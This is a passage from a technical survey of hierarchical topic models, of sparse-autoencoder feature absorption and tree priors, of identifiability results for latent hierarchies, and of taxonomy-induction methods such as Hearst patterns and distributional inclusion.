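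Paisley and colleagues' model used about 12 topics per document on 1.8 million *New York Times* articles, whereas hLDA with three levels would have used three. Their model also predicted unseen words better than hLDA on the two larger of three small collections of abstracts. To get a sensible starting tree, they grouped documents by word frequencies, subtracted each group's average from its members and grouped the remainders again. The subtraction resembles the one in matching pursuit.

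In a tree, each topic has only one parent. *Pachinko Allocation* (Li and McCallum, 2006) uses a directed acyclic graph instead, so a topic can have several parents. In the model's simplest form, only the lowest topics produce words, and the nodes above them represent which topics tend to occur together. An animal node would have dog and cat topics under it but no vocabulary of its own.

Mimno, Li and McCallum (2007), in *Mixtures of Hierarchical Topics with Pachinko Allocation*, gave every node its own words. Their example of a topic that needs two parents contains "games", "players" and "points", which are used in both sports and computer games. In a tree, those two subjects could share this topic only if both were its descendants. A dog topic could likewise have both canines and domestic animals as parents.

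This flexibility weakens the link between child and parent. Every upper topic connects to every lower one, and only the learned weights show which connections matter. Before the model draws a word from the dog topic, it must choose an upper topic, but that needn't be the animal topic. Mimno and colleagues found that each upper topic put most of its weight on a few lower topics, so a hierarchy can be read from the weights, though the model doesn't enforce one. The user also has to choose the number of topics on each level. In *Nonparametric Bayes Pachinko Allocation*, Li, Blei and McCallum (2012) describe choosing the structure as harder than in LDA and use a nonparametric prior to infer it from the documents.

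In another family of models, "parent" has the opposite meaning from the one in hLDA. One example is hierarchical ARTM, which *Analysis and tuning of hierarchical topic models based on Renyi entropy approach* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2021) compares with two other models. It learns one level at a time and approximates each parent topic as a mixture of topics on the level below. Its animal topic would summarize the dog and cat topics and contain their words. The HSAE's parent-child loss treats parents similarly.

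### Neural networks and language models

More recent models replace Gibbs sampling with neural networks. They usually use a variational autoencoder, a network trained to turn a document into topic proportions and rebuild the document's words from them. *Modeling Document and Section Hierarchies in Embedding Space* (2026) describes several designs. A tree-structured neural topic model from 2020 uses recurrent networks to generate a tree with no fixed size. HyperMiner, from 2022, places words and topics in hyperbolic space, where room grows quickly with distance from the centre, much as the number of nodes in a tree does with depth. TraCo, from 2024, learns how strongly each child topic depends on each parent.

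Other methods find flat topics first, then cluster them into a tree. According to *CobwebTM* (2026), which surveys these approaches, neural models usually need the whole collection at once and constrain the structure, so they don't adapt easily to a stream of new documents.

Some neural models tie parents and children together with a loss instead of a strict rule. *Label Semantic Expansion via Label Guided Neural Topic Modeling* (2026) starts from a hierarchy of labels that people supply. Going up, the loss compares a document's weight on "animal" with the total weight on the children of "animal", which suits an is-a relation. Going down, it compares the weights on the children with a projection of the parent's weight. If this projection divides the weight equally between "dog" and "cat", the loss penalises the correct weights for a document entirely about dogs. The paper describes the constraint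 as soft, so the fit to the documents can presumably override it.

Language models can also write the hierarchy directly. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) describes two such systems. TopicGPT gives a language model one text at a time together with the topics found so far, and it stops early once 200 texts have added nothing new. TnT-LLM summarises a sample of documents, drafts a taxonomy from one batch of summaries, and uses later batches to add, split or merge categories. These topics have names and definitions, which makes them easier to read than lists of probable words. But a language model has already learned in training that dogs are animals, so it could add this link even if the documents contained no evidence for it.

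The new systems also have failures. *SC-Taxo* (2026) reports that language models without enough structural guidance drift from a category's meaning and invent nodes that fit only a few abstracts. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Taxonomy Generation for Scientific Papers via LLM-Guided Multi-Aspect Clustering* (2025) compares a generated tree of methods for compressing language models with one made by people. The two trees group the methods differently, and the paper treats both groupings as valid because the deeper levels are subjective. Researchers still use hLDA as a baseline, as in *TaxCE* (2026), so its weaknesses remain relevant.

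### What the levels represent

The root of an hLDA tree usually collects frequent words. In all three collections of abstracts that Blei and colleagues studied, the root contained function words such as "the" and "of". This is easy to recognise and does little harm, but it leaves a three-level tree with only two levels for subjects.

Even at the levels that look meaningful, a word's level depends on how many documents share it. In a general news collection, hLDA might put "fur" and "animal" in an animal topic on the second level. If every article were about animals, it would tend to put the same words at the root with "the". The word "animal" might not be among the animal topic's most probable words, since people who write about dogs mostly use the word "dog". hLDA uses only the words in the documents, whereas a language model's activation for "dog" could represent "animal" even if that word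 never appears.

Below the root, the levels tend to follow themes. In Paisley and colleagues' *New York Times* tree, the sports topic branches into individual sports, which is a reasonable is-a relation. These then appear to branch into teams, but a team is not a kind of sport. The foreign affairs topic divides by region and then by smaller region or issue. These divisions are useful for organising a newspaper, and the models work as designed. Blei and colleagues do not formally define a topic's abstraction and rely instead on patterns of usage in the collection.

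A topic also combines several concepts. A dog topic would give high probabilities to "dog", "leash", "bark" and "vet", because these words occur in the same articles. Even a tree that correctly placed this topic under an animal topic wouldn't show that a dog is an animal and a leash isn't. An SAE can at least learn separate latents for "dog" and "leash", although it may connect them wrongly.

### Different settings, different trees

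The restaurant process is supposed to let the documents determine the size of the tree, but the settings still have a large effect. Blei and colleagues' tree for the computer science journal had 25 topics when they limited it to three levels and fixed the settings by hand, and about 140 when they allowed any depth and inferred the settings along with the tree. For their largest collection, they lowered $\gamma$ to keep the tree at a reasonable size.

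Mimno and colleagues found that $\eta$ matters much more than $\gamma$. On 5,000 medical abstracts, hLDA gave about 10 upper topics and 100 lower ones with $\eta = 0.1$, but about 15 upper and more than 300 lower ones with $\eta = 0.01$. A small $\eta$ makes a document less likely to join a topic that lacks some of its words, so more documents open new branches.

Koltcov and colleagues tested a wider range on collections that people had already labelled. They ran hLDA ten times with each setting and recorded the smallest and largest numbers of topics. For a set of scientific abstracts and a set of Amazon product reviews, the results included:

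| $\eta$ | Abstracts, upper level | Abstracts, lower level | Reviews, upper level | Reviews, lower level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 482–652 | 1,751–2,242 | 108–148 | 561–654 |
| 0.01 | 68–93 | 325–453 | 23–36 | 108–122 |
| 0.2 | 2–5 | 6–13 | 3 | 5–6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2–3 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Human labels | 7 | 33 | 6 | 27 |

None of these settings comes close to the human labels on both levels. Koltcov and colleagues conclude that hLDA is too unstable for practical use. That may be too strong, because they report no results for values between 0.01 and 0.2, where the counts would pass the human ones. But a user without labels couldn't identify the right value with either of the two quality measures in the study.

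Koltcov and colleagues also complain that repeated runs with the same settings give different results. Mimno and colleagues had called the number of topics consistent across runs, at 7 to 13 upper topics and 85 to 106 lowest ones. The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In nearly all of Koltcov and colleagues' results, the largest count for a setting was at most about two and a half times the smallest. Changing $\eta$ could multiply the count by several hundred, so the choice of setting is the bigger problem. Similar counts don't guarantee similar trees, since two runs could each find ten upper topics but divide the documents differently.

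Chen and colleagues explain why different runs of a sampler get stuck in different trees. Suppose an early sweep merges dogs and cars into one topic, and topics for breeds and engines grow beneath it. To repair this, the sampler would have to create a second topic and move some of the descendants there, but it moves only one document at a time, and the intermediate arrangements fit badly. Even a single document rarely moves, because the log-probabilities of its words under different paths can differ by hundreds. Its words are also assigned to levels that suit the current path, which makes every other path look worse than it is. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by ignoring the current word levels when choosing paths in the early sweeps, and obtained better models.

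Hierarchical ARTM was the most stable of the three models that Koltcov and colleagues compared, with results that hardly depended on the random initialization. For the scientific abstracts, their entropy measure gave estimates of 10 upper-level topics and 36 to 42 lower-level topics, which were fairly close to the human labels. However, the measure works for at most two levels because the words of deeper topics become too rare.

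### Cost

Chen and colleagues report that, until 2017, researchers had tried hLDA only on thousands of documents and tens of topics. For every document, the sampler has to compare all existing paths and every place a new one could branch off. Updating documents in parallel is also difficult, because two computers may each open a new branch, and it is then unclear whether the two should be the same. On 3,000 newspaper articles, the standard program took 4,200 seconds for 70 sweeps, while Chen and colleagues' version took 38 seconds. Their version samples large topics with a fast method suited to parallel computing, and small topics with a slower, more accurate one. With 50 machines, it fitted a tree to 131 million documents in seven hours.

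That tree had 1,722 topics, and the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 has more than 9,000 times as many latents. Depth adds to the difficulty, because the number of possible nodes multiplies with every level. With ten branches at each node, a three-level tree has 111 nodes and a six-level tree has 111,111. Paisley and colleagues note that people usually stop at three levels for this reason. A three-level tree can include "animal" and "dog" below the root, but not "spaniel" below "dog".

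## Can a hierarchical latent variable model be fitted to activations instead?

Nobody seems to have fitted a hierarchical topic model to a network's activations, although much of the groundwork exists. Topic models are latent variable models, which explain data through hidden variables such as the topics behind a document's words. The standard SAE loss matches a latent variable model with independent topics. Replacing independence with a tree would remove the incentive for full absorption but not for soft absorption. It would also be necessary to show that the data determine the tree, and several existing proofs of this exclude strict is-a relations.

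### The SAE loss as a topic model

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, adapted LDA from word counts to embeddings, which are activations that represent a whole text or image. Where LDA draws words from topics, their model draws small vectors and adds them up. The imaginary process is:

1. Choose the document's topic proportions $\theta$ from a Dirichlet distribution, as in LDA.
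2. Choose how many vectors to add up.
3. For each vector, choose a topic according to $\theta$, then a direction close to the topic's average direction, then a positive strength.
4. Add up the vectors and some random noise.

Under three assumptions, finding the most probable explanation of an embedding becomes SAE training. First, there are very many vectors and each is very small, so each topic's vectors add up to a smoothly varying total. Second, all vectors from one topic point in exactly the same direction, which acts as a decoder vector. Third, the topics' totals are independent of one another given the proportions.

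Let $s$ be the combined strength of all topics, so that topic $k$ has the activation $a_k = s\theta_k$, and let the columns of $W$ be the topic directions. The most probable explanation of an embedding $x$ then minimises

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert x - Wa\rVert_2^2 + \beta s + (1-\kappa)\log s + \sum_k (1-\alpha_k)\log \theta_k.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $\beta$ and $\kappa$ describe how the combined strength varies, and the $\alpha_k$ describe which proportions are likely. If $\kappa$ and every $\alpha_k$ are 1, both logarithmic terms vanish. Since the activations are non-negative and add up to $s$, the remaining terms are the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. This is the standard SAE loss with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta$, so noisier embeddings justify a stronger penalty.

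Two steps of this derivation fit poorly together. Girrbach and Akata need a large $\kappa$ to treat each topic's actual share of the total as equal to its intended proportion, but they need $\kappa = 1$ to get the L1 penalty. The result doesn't depend on the large-$\kappa$ step, because the most probable activations minimise the same loss if each latent's strength independently follows an exponential distribution, in which small values are the most likely.

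TopK SAEs correspond to the cruder assumption that exactly $k$ topics are active and that every such explanation is equally likely before we see the embedding. Under this assumption, "dog" is as likely to occur with "tractor" as with "animal".

Girrbach and Akata conclude that latents are themes that combine to explain an embedding, rather than separate controls for steering a model. The derivation shows exactly what the loss assumes, but it can't establish that conclusion by itself, because the same loss also follows from a model without topics.

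### Why independence matters

An is-a relation violates the third assumption, independence. In the earlier toy data, "animal" is present on 25% of inputs and "dog" on 5%. If the two were independent, only a quarter of the inputs with a dog would contain an animal, but all of them do. The topic proportions could in principle connect the two topics, but the prior that produces the L1 penalty treats all pairs of topics alike. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that the assumption limits their derivation to SAEs with independent features. They suggest that Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs could lead to hierarchical topic models, and leave that work to others.

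The SAE loss also assumes that the latents at one token are independent of those at the next, and that about the same number of concepts are active at every token (*Priors in Time*, 2025). If concepts build up over a passage, later activations may need more latents than the SAE allows.

In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) studied the same assumption in images. A vision model computes one activation for each patch of an image, and shuffling these activations would not change the SAE loss. The loss does not favour one latent that fires on a whole dog over several that each fire on scattered pieces of it. Mencattini and colleagues found such fragments in trained SAEs, where latents that should cover an object left holes inside it.

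They replaced the independent prior with one that splits each patch's code into two parts. The first part should vary little between neighbouring patches, and the second captures local detail such as edges. The change affects only training, so it works with existing SAE designs. On artificial data, it improved the recovery of the true concepts in 288 of 300 settings, but it had an advantage because those data had the same kind of spatial structure as the new prior. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, latents also matched concepts better with all four SAE designs tested, although the SAEs reconstructed fine detail less accurately. Changing the prior can therefore change which concepts an SAE finds, but this experiment concerns neighbouring patches, not parent and child concepts.

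### What a tree prior would change

None of these papers calculates what a tree prior would do to absorption, but the two-latent model makes it easy to work out. Take the toy frequencies again, and measure the cost of each on/off pattern by the negative natural logarithm of its probability, in units called nats. Under an independent prior, the animal latent is on with probability 0.25 and off with probability 0.75, whatever the dog latent does. Firing it beside the dog latent therefore costs

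$$-\log 0.25 - (-\log 0.75) = \log 3 \approx 1.1 \text{ nats}$$

more than leaving it silent. The rarer the parent, the higher the charge. For the running example, in which 10% of tokens are about animals, it is $\log 9$, or about 2.2 nats.

A tree prior first samples whether "animal" is on, and "dog" can be on only if it is. "Animal" is on with probability 0.25, and one animal input in five is about a dog, so the probability that both are on is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, the same as the probability that "dog" is on. The prior therefore adds no penalty for having "animal" on along with "dog", and it gives zero probability to "dog" being on while "animal" is off.

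The strengths need a prior too. The table below uses the L1 penalty with $\beta = 1$, and decoder vectors of length 1. It gives the costs of three codes for a dog token, all of which reconstruct the token perfectly:

| Code for a dog token | Strength of animal latent | Strength of dog latent | On/off cost, independent prior | On/off cost, tree prior | Cost of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
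| No absorption | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.38 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Soft absorption ($\delta = 0.9$) | 0.10 | 1.35 | 4.38 | 3.00 | 1.45 |
| Full absorption | 0 | 1.41 | 3.28 | Forbidden | 1.41 |

With the independent prior, full absorption has the lowest penalty on both counts. The tree prior rules out full absorption but doesn't distinguish the first two codes, since the animal latent is on in both. Of the two, soft absorption has the lower L1 penalty. The L1 penalty keeps shrinking the animal latent towards zero, and the tree prior only stops it from reaching zero. The gates in an H-SAE or a Tree SAE also fail to prevent soft absorption.

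Closing the gap requires a prior that also connects the strengths. For example, the prior could give high probability to "animal" being about as strong on dogs as on other animals, which would make a strength of 0.10 very unlikely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's generator of artificial data has a related option that makes a child's strength depend on its parent's. The tree penalty based on the largest activation in each group, from the older work on sparse coding, also connects strengths.

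A model that learned the dependence from data would not necessarily find the tree. Suppose the prior's frequencies adapt to how often the latents fire. The average on/off cost per input is then:

| | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Clean latents, independent prior | 0.76 |
| Fully absorbed latents, independent prior | 0.70 |
| Clean latents, tree prior | 0.69 |
| Fully absorbed latents, prior in which the two latents exclude each other | 0.69 |

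The last two rows are equal because both describe the same three cases (no animal, another animal, a dog) with the right probabilities. A model free to learn any dependence between its latents could represent dogs either way and fit the on/off patterns equally well. To ensure that it learns the tree, the designer has to build in the rule that a child implies its parent.

### Topic models built on SAE latents

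Existing combinations of topic models and SAEs keep the topics flat. *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez et al., 2025) replaces the words in a topic model with SAE latents. The method runs each document through a language model and an SAE, then counts the tokens on which each latent's activation exceeds the 80th percentile of its nonzero activations. It also uses a language model to remove latents that seem spurious or irrelevant to topics, such as those for grammar.

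Zheng and colleagues then gave the counts to three topic models, which they call mechanistic topic models. The first is LDA, with latents in place of words, so a topic is a probability distribution over latents. The second represents each topic as an activation vector and uses the SAE's encoder to find the corresponding latents. The third, an adaptation of BERTopic, represents each document by a weighted sum of decoder vectors and clusters the documents.

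Across eight datasets, these models matched or exceeded word-based and neural topic models on coherence measures, which score how well the items in a topic belong together. When a language model compared topic descriptions in pairs, it consistently picked the ones from these models. The difference is clearest for texts whose subject isn't evident from individual words. For Phillis Wheatley's poem "On Being Brought from Africa to America", ordinary LDA found a religious topic and some broad poetic ones. The version with latents also found topics for the poem's historical setting and for race and cultural identity.

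This approach could hide absorption. If the animal latent doesn't fire on dogs, a topic can still contain both the animal and dog latents, because documents that mention dogs often mention other animals. But a leash latent would join the same topic for the same reason. The counting rule also keeps only about the strongest fifth of each latent's firings, so an animal latent that fires weakly on dogs would usually get no count for them. The counts given to LDA then contain even less evidence that "dog" falls under "animal" than the SAE's activations do.

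Girrbach and Akata build topics by merging SAE latents. They train the SAE on document embeddings and, for each latent, learn a distribution over words from the documents on which it fires. They represent each latent by its most probable words and group similar latents into any chosen number of topics. A separate background distribution accounts for common words, much as the root topic does in hierarchical LDA.

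They compared the result with eight neural topic models on five text collections. In one test, a language model had to find an intruder mixed in with five words from the same topic. A random guess would be right 17% of the time. In a second test, topics were rated from 0 to 100 on how related their top words are.

| | Intruder found, 50 topics | Intruder found, 500 topics | Rating, 50 topics | Rating, 500 topics |
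|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged SAE latents | 54% | 40% | 77 | 71 |
| Best other model | 45% | 32% | 70 | 60 |

The merged latents also gave the most coherent topics on three image collections, although some other models found more varied topics there. But coherence doesn't distinguish is-a relations from association.

Merging produces two levels, with topics above and latents below, but the topics are only groups of latents. If the SAE has an animal latent, it joins the dog latent in a group instead of becoming the dog latent's parent. Each latent also belongs to exactly one group, so no concept can have two parents.

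No study appears to have fitted a hierarchical topic model to activations or to SAE latents. Hierarchical LDA would be an awkward choice because it assigns each document a single path through the topic tree. The activation at the word "dog" might also represent that the sentence is a question and that the speaker is angry, which would need several paths. The model of Paisley and colleagues allows several paths, but it generates word counts. A version for activations would also need to model how strongly each concept is active, and it would need a fast encoder to replace the slow search over trees.

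### When the data determine the hierarchy

Even a perfect fitting procedure would need identifiability, meaning that only one set of hidden variables can produce the observed data, apart from differences such as relabelling. This can fail, as in the example with three cases, where clean and absorbed latents can describe exactly the same activations.

A theory from educational testing directly covers the is-a constraint. In *Identifiability of Hierarchical Latent Attribute Models* (Gu and Xu, 2019), the hidden variables are skills that a student has or lacks. A student can't have a skill without its prerequisites, just as a text can't be about a dog without being about an animal. In one example, two skills depend on a third, the way "dog" and "cat" depend on "animal".

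Each test question requires certain skills. Students who have all of them answer correctly unless they make a careless mistake, and other students answer correctly only by guessing. The goal of the theory is to infer, from the pattern of right and wrong answers, which skills each question requires and which skills are prerequisites for others.

A question that requires "dog" gets the same answers as one that requires "dog" and "animal", because everyone with the "dog" skill also has the "animal" skill. Gu and Xu show that we can therefore recover the questions' requirements from the data, except for whether they include such redundant parents. A dog latent is ambiguous in a similar way, because its decoder vector may or may not contain the animal direction.

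The hierarchy itself is identifiable under stronger conditions:

- The number of skills is known.
- For each skill, there is a question known to test that skill alone.
- At least three questions test each skill, not counting redundant parents.
- The remaining questions still distinguish every skill from the others.

An English grammar exam with 28 questions and three skills meets the requirements on how questions relate to skills. Activations are harder to fit. One could treat each latent as a question, and whether it fires on an input as the answer. The second condition would then require a latent that is known to track only "animal" and that also fires on dogs, but absorption removes such latents.

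### Discrete concepts in images

Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, asked when a hierarchy of concepts can be recovered from images. In their model, each image depends on low-level concepts with distinct values, such as the shape of a dog's eyes, and on continuous attributes, such as lighting. Higher-level concepts explain why the low-level ones occur together. For example, a dog's breed explains why certain eyes come with certain fur.

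The first stage of the recovery identifies which combination of low-level concepts produced an image. This is possible in principle if different combinations of concepts and attributes always give different images, and changing an attribute gradually changes the image gradually. Each combination of low-level concepts then has its own continuous set of possible images, and these sets never overlap. The second stage separates the individual concepts. It also requires that no concept affects only a subset of the observed variables that another affects. Eyes and ears, for instance, meet this condition because they appear in different parts of the picture.

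The second stage infers higher levels from the joint probabilities of the low-level concepts. If a hidden variable with two values fully explains the connection between two groups of concepts, the table of their joint probabilities is a mixture of two patterns, however large the table is. Kong, Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the smallest number of patterns needed equals the number of states of the hidden variables that separate the groups. A search algorithm uses these numbers to place the hidden variables in a graph. For this to work, the hidden variables need enough children and neighbours, and they can't be part of a triangle of directly connected variables. Even then, the data may not determine the direction of some arrows.

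On nine artificial graphs with continuous observations, the method recovered the structure with an F1 score of 0.93 to 0.98. An earlier method that can't handle higher levels reached 0.63 to 0.69.

The theory requires every joint combination of values to have a probability above zero. Lee and Gu (2025) make the same assumption for on/off hidden variables in *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models*. Strict is-a relations violate it. If "dog" and "animal" are on/off variables, for example, the probability that dog is on while animal is off is zero. These theorems therefore can't guarantee that an is-a hierarchy can be recovered, although they don't prove that recovery is impossible.

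Lee and Gu also prove that recovery in their general setting requires each hidden variable to affect at least three observed variables, and that the set one hidden variable affects can't lie inside the set another affects. Without further assumptions, a hidden variable that affects no observed variable directly can't be recovered, since removing it can leave the probabilities of the data unchanged. An abstract "animal" variable would have this problem if it affected the data only through variables for dogs, cats and other kinds. The geometry that Park and colleagues proposed avoids the problem because "animal" has its own direction in the activation.

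Kong, Chen and colleagues also applied their ideas to a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. They added words to the text prompt at different steps. "Dog" affected the picture only if it was there from the start, while "wide eyes" still worked when added at step 5, so they placed "dog" on a higher level. Changing the prompt from "a dog" to "a big dog" altered the eyes but not the branches of a nearby tree, so they drew a link from "dog" to "eyes" and none from "dog" to "branch". The link from "dog" to "eyes" connects a whole to its part rather than a category to a subcategory. They also state that their theory gives no direct guarantees for diffusion models.

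### Higher concepts as effects of lower ones

In the models so far, high-level concepts influence lower-level ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie et al., 2025) reverses this direction. Its example is a bicycle, which needs wheels, a frame and handlebars in the right arrangement. If a model generated each part independently given "bicycle", the wheels might end up detached from the frame. Adding connections between all the parts could prevent this, but it would make the graph very dense. In a selection model, "bicycle" is instead an effect of its parts and is present only when they form a suitable arrangement. Among pictures of bicycles, the parts therefore depend on one another without extra connections.

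The main theorem says that the concepts on every level are identifiable one by one, up to a reversible change of scale for each. It has four conditions:

- The image contains full information about the concepts.
- The probabilities vary smoothly.
- Lower concepts respond in sufficiently different ways when a higher concept changes.
- Each lower concept has a distinctive set of connections, so that some group of higher concepts has only that one in common.

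The last condition favors simple graphs by requiring the learned model to use no more connections than the true one. The proof uses the text that accompanies each image to identify the highest-level visual concepts, then uses each level to identify the one below it.

The researchers illustrate the need for variety with knights and horses. If the two always appear together, a model will learn one concept that combines them. Dogs and animals are a one-sided case, because dogs never appear without animals but animals do appear without dogs.

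Kong, Xie and colleagues tested the approach on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained TopK SAEs at timesteps 899, 500 and 100, which range from a mostly noisy image to a nearly finished one. They connected latents across timesteps with the standard PC algorithm, which removes links between variables that are independent after accounting for other variables. In one graph, a latent for a cat's whole face sits above one for the centre of the face, with latents for the eyes and mouth at the lowest level. Steering the whole-face latent changed the face and fur, while steering an eye latent changed mainly the eyes.

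Two measurements support the general order from coarse to fine:

| Timestep | Share of the image that the strongest latent covers | Similarity to the original after switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| 899 | 53% | 0.948 |
| 500 | 30% | 0.995 |
| 100 | 27% | 0.999 |

The similarity scores come from CLIP, and 1 means no change. They are weak evidence for a hierarchy of concepts, since any change to a nearly finished image can affect only its details. Neither measurement tests whether the individual links are right. The levels do seem useful for editing. When the researchers used them to add a tabby pattern to cats' faces, the edited images stayed closer to the originals (0.93) than those edited with an SAE that ignored the levels (0.83).

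The graphs also depended on the number of active latents. With too many, nearly everything was connected, and with too few, the graph left out parts of the face. The comparison was visual, so the experiment doesn't provide a rule for choosing that number.

As in the earlier diffusion experiment, the relation between wheels and bicycles, or eyes and faces, is part-of, not is-a. One could write an is-a relation in the same form, with "animal" as the effect of "dog", "cat" and the other kinds, present whenever any of them is. But the theorem covers only continuous variables with smooth probabilities, which excludes this on/off rule. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses discrete variables in a selection model, but they represent steps and strategies in written reasoning, not categories.

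### Results that allow parents and children

Two other theories permit is-a relations and deal directly with activations. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) allows any dependence between concepts. It shows that, under certain conditions, a language model's activation is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of each value of each concept, given the text so far. An is-a relation would then appear as an inequality between log-probabilities. Because every dog is an animal, the log-probability that a text is about an animal can never be lower than the log-probability that it is about a dog, whatever the input.

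Recovering the log-probabilities from the mixture is a separate problem with many possible solutions. Liu and colleagues choose among them by requiring that only a few concepts have high probability at once. This requirement could reintroduce the pressure towards absorption found in SAEs.

Peng and colleagues are more hopeful about SAEs. In their theory, a large enough SAE recovers both parent and child even when the child never occurs alone, provided that exactly one child is active at a time and the strengths of parent and child occur in many different combinations. This variation matters because one latent can represent "animal" and "dog" only in a fixed ratio, so it can't accurately reconstruct inputs with strong "animal" and weak "dog" as well as inputs with the reverse.

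The theory predicts three stages as an SAE grows. A small SAE has one latent for the whole family, a medium one has a latent for each combination of parent and child, and a large one has separate latents for the parent and each child. The parent's latent therefore disappears in the middle stage and later returns, as the latent for the letter "a" did in the experiments. The SAEs in which Chanin and colleagues saw absorption grow with width may still have been in the middle stage, but showing that would require evidence from much wider SAEs.

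### Which conditions can be checked?

Some of the conditions are about the true hidden variables, which nobody can observe in a real network. Others are testable, at least for concepts that someone has already labelled:

| Condition | Where it is needed | Can it be checked on a network? |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of concepts is possible | Kong, Chen and colleagues; Lee and Gu | Yes, with labels; strict is-a relations fail |
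| No concept affects only a subset of what another affects | Kong, Chen and colleagues; Lee and Gu | Yes, for known directions |
| Some measurement tracks each concept alone | Gu and Xu | Only for labelled concepts |
| The data contain full information about the concepts | Kong, Xie and colleagues; Kong, Chen and colleagues; approximately, Liu and colleagues | Partly, with probes |
| The true graph has few connections | Kong, Xie and colleagues | No, only the recovered graph is visible |
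| The vocabulary vectors differ in every dimension of the activation | Liu and colleagues | Yes, from the model's weights |
| Parent and child strengths vary in many combinations | Peng and colleagues | Roughly, with probes |

The second condition probably fails if the observed variables are individual neurons. Because of superposition, "animal" and "dog" may both affect nearly all of them. Any guarantee for activations would then have to come from other assumptions, such as linearity and sparsity.

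The last condition may be the most useful to test for is-a relations. A researcher could take labelled dog tokens and measure how strongly each activation represents "animal" and the refinement that distinguishes dogs from other animals. If the two strengths varied separately, keeping two latents would lower the SAE's reconstruction error. If they always rose and fell together, one combined latent could reconstruct every dog token, so separating them would not lower the error.

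## How do taxonomy-induction methods find is-a relations, and where do they fail?

Taxonomy induction usually starts from a list of terms, so it only has to work out which terms are kinds of others, not which concepts exist. The evidence can come from phrases that signal an is-a relation, from the contexts that words share, from labelled examples or from a language model's answers. All of these sources have gaps and errors, so a second stage usually turns the evidence into a consistent tree or graph. Some of the errors recur in SAEs, because activation coverage applies to latents a test that was first used on words.

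### Phrases that state the relation

Some phrases state an is-a relation almost directly. *Automatic Acquisition of Hyponyms from Large Text Corpora* (Hearst, 1992) gives the example "the bow lute, such as the Bambara ndang", from which readers who have never heard of a Bambara ndang will still conclude that it is a kind of bow lute. Hearst listed six such patterns, including "animals such as dogs", "dogs and other animals" and "animals, especially dogs". To find more, one can take a known pair, such as England and country, and look for wording that recurs where the two appear together. Hearst tried the same procedure on part-of relations with little success, because the phrases it found also expressed other relations.

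Pattern matches are usually right but rare. An encyclopedia of 8.6 million words contained 7,067 sentences with "such as". Hearst extracted 152 relations from these when accepting only unmodified nouns, and 330 under slightly looser rules. About 20 million words of the *New York Times* yielded 46 relations under the strict rule. WordNet had both words for 106 of the encyclopedia relations and already contained 61 of those relations. The other 45 weren't necessarily wrong, since WordNet is incomplete.

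Some matches were wrong. One made "king" a kind of institution, and another made "aircraft" a kind of target, which is true only in some contexts. A third put the oilbird *Steatornis* under "species", though the text presumably meant a species of bird.

A larger collection of text helps. In *Hearst Patterns Revisited*, Roller, Kiela and Nickel (2018) searched Wikipedia and a large news archive and found 431,000 distinct pairs that at least two different patterns had matched. To fill the remaining gaps, they smoothed the table of matches so that words with similar matches got similar scores. If the text contains "pets such as ferrets" but never "animals such as ferrets", the smoothed table can still connect ferrets to animals, because other pets appear with both words.

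On BLESS, a test set that mixes true is-a pairs with siblings, parts and random pairs, smoothing raised average precision from 0.45 to 0.76. A score of 1 means every true pair ranks above every false one. But on a test set with many rare words, the smoothed method scored only 0.44, about the same as the best method that didn't use patterns.

### Comparing contexts

Distributional methods don't need the two words to appear in the same sentence. They rely on the distributional inclusion hypothesis, which holds that a child's contexts should be a subset of its parent's. Anything that people write about dogs, such as feeding them, they should also write about animals. A common measure of this is

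$$\text{inclusion}(x \to y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i\,[y_i > 0]}{\sum_i x_i},$$

where $x_i$ is how strongly word $x$ is associated with context $i$, and the bracket is 1 if word $y$ ever occurs in that context and 0 otherwise. Suppose "dog" occurs six times with "feed", three times with "run" and once with "bark", while "animal" occurs with the first two but never with "bark". The inclusion of "dog" in "animal" is then 0.9.

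In *The Distributional Inclusion Hypotheses and Lexical Entailment*, Geffet and Dagan (2005) tested the hypothesis in both directions on 400 ordered pairs of nouns. Their relation was somewhat broader than is-a and also covered synonyms. Of the 113 pairs in which one word implied the other, 97 passed the inclusion test, but so did 42 pairs without that relation. General words caused some of these false positives. For example, every context tested for "violence" also occurred with "element", although violence isn't a kind of element.

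Nearly all of the 16 true pairs that failed did so because a word had several senses. "Capital" can mean a town, but it also occurs in phrases like "capital flow", where "town" doesn't fit. When Geffet and Dagan judged senses instead of words, only two true pairs still failed.

The results also depend on what counts as context. Geffet and Dagan counted a word as context only if it stood in the right grammatical relation to the noun. When they counted any nearby word instead, almost every noun appeared to include almost every other.

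People's choice of words can also break inclusion. Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016) point out in *Hypernyms under Siege* that nobody writes "the vertebrate barks", because a more specific word suits the sentence better. This is a little like absorption, since the general word is missing where a specific one is available.

Shwartz and colleagues compared many measures, including one based on the reverse hypothesis, that the parent's contexts lie inside the child's, and found that none was best in every case. Measuring inclusion over grammatical contexts was good at separating kinds from parts. For example, "car" and "wheel" share many nearby words, but they appear with different verbs because cars and wheels do different things.

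Related words are still a serious problem for inclusion. In the comparison by Roller and colleagues, inclusion beat the patterns on a test set whose false pairs were random, with a best score of 0.89, but its best score on BLESS was only 0.19. BLESS also has a smaller share of true pairs, which lowers every method's score, but the patterns' scores fell much less.

### The same test applied to latents

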